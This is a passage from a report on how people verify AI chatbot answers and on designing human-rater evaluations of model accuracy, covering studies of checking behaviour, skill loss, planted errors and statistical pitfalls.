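Checking seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on checking. People who trusted chatbots less checked more often, as did people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot. A tool that people use only when they feel doubt will therefore mostly help those who already check.

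Links to sources may even discourage checking. People interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* took links as assurance that an answer was accurate. They checked mainly when an answer contradicted what they believed or when the stakes were high. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI search results, found that credible-looking sources made people less likely to verify an answer, and that prompts to verify did not make them more likely to. Quotations may have worked better at DeepMind partly because raters could read them without clicking a link, and because checking was their job.

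### Does help build the skill or weaken it?

People who use a checking tool might learn from it, or they might stop practising. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people over four weeks (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four news items, two real and two fake, each a picture with a headline. They discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

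The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. But their unaided accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points from one session to the next. Accuracy on real items held steady. This is the reverse of course A in the worked example, because people caught fewer falsehoods without accepting any more true items.

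There is only weak evidence that this apparent loss of skill is lasting. The scores from the start of each session are a better test, since participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Those scores fell by 6.8 points, which may be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). There is no sign of a lasting gain either.

The larger fall could have several causes. People may have relied on the chatbot and then struggled without it, or they may have been tired after a 40-minute session and less interested by the third one. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same tasks without AI, which would have helped separate these explanations. They also lost or excluded 38 of their 105 recruits. The fake items were AI-generated, so participants could catch some by noticing a machine-made picture, which is a different skill from judging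 whether a statement is true.

The researchers had also removed beforehand six items that the chatbot misjudged. This made its help look better than it would be in everyday use and gave participants little reason to question it. By the end, 18 of the 67 participants had become more confident that the chatbot was teaching them, although the group's unaided scores had not improved.

A chatbot that asks guiding questions might teach people more. Participants tended to do better alone on fake items after conversations in which the chatbot had asked such questions (a correlation of 0.29). But the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so about one would reach statistical significance by chance. The results for the raters at Google DeepMind are more hopeful. Their unaided accuracy rose after rounds of fact-checking in which many had used an AI assistant, though the better raters may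 have been more likely to return.

### Using lay raters to evaluate models

AI developers pay people to judge their models' answers, and use the judgements to test and train the models. If raters miss errors in fluent answers, developers will overestimate their models' accuracy, and training may reward the errors.

Lay raters can still improve on a model that is more accurate than they are, if they judge the right items. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict on most sentences but sent those with low confidence to raters who could see quotations. The raters' majority votes, combined with the AI's other verdicts, were 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, using both raters and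 model was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the more accurate of the two.

To find out how many errors raters miss, an evaluator has to mix in answers already known to be true or false. Irons and colleagues made false answers from 15 that one of them had confirmed as correct. They asked the same model for plausible but incorrect versions, then edited these to match the true answers in format and detail. One article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut attacks on grouse nests from 53% to 22%. The false version reported an equally precise 35% rise in breeding success. Without this matching, raters could catch planted errors by their style.

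Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than errors a model makes naturally. An evaluation should include some natural errors that experts have found, and report results for the two kinds separately. Errors should also be about as common as in real use, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

When errors are rare, a test needs many answers to measure how well raters catch them. If raters catch 12 of 20 false answers, their true hit rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. But if only 5% of answers are false, a test needs 4,000 answers to include 200 false ones. Both ranges assume independent judgements, so if one rater judges all 200 false answers, an evaluator learns little about raters in general.

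The next step is to score both kinds of mistake, accepting false output and rejecting correct output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, planted errors in three of five tasks and reported over-reliance and under-reliance separately. From these two rates, an evaluator can calculate d', which measures how well people tell correct output from false, and c, which measures how readily they accept output in general. Together they show whether a tool improved judgement or only changed trust. If raters also have to supply the right answer, their corrections need a separate score.

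Studies need to report results for wrong outputs separately, and this matters more the better the model is. Suppose Sonnet had been right on 90% of the questions, and its candidate answers had changed raters' accuracy on right and wrong ones by the same amounts as before. The raters' overall accuracy would have risen by 5 points, and the assistant would have looked like a success. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the DeepMind results came out, Bridgers (2024) described how an overall gain from assistance can hide a loss on the cases where the model is wrong.

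A fair comparison also requires assigning help to raters at random and treating all their answers the same way. Shi and colleagues describe two mistakes they caught in their own data. On one set of factual questions, unaided groups at first had about seven answers per question and assisted groups about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unaided groups looked better than they should have. On another set, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of the answers from raters who used the second assistant. This difference accounted for most of the assistant's apparent advantage on those questions.

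Evaluators need to repeat these tests as raters gain experience. The quotations helped DeepMind's raters at first but had stopped helping by the later round, so an evaluator who relied on the first result would have kept using them without benefit.
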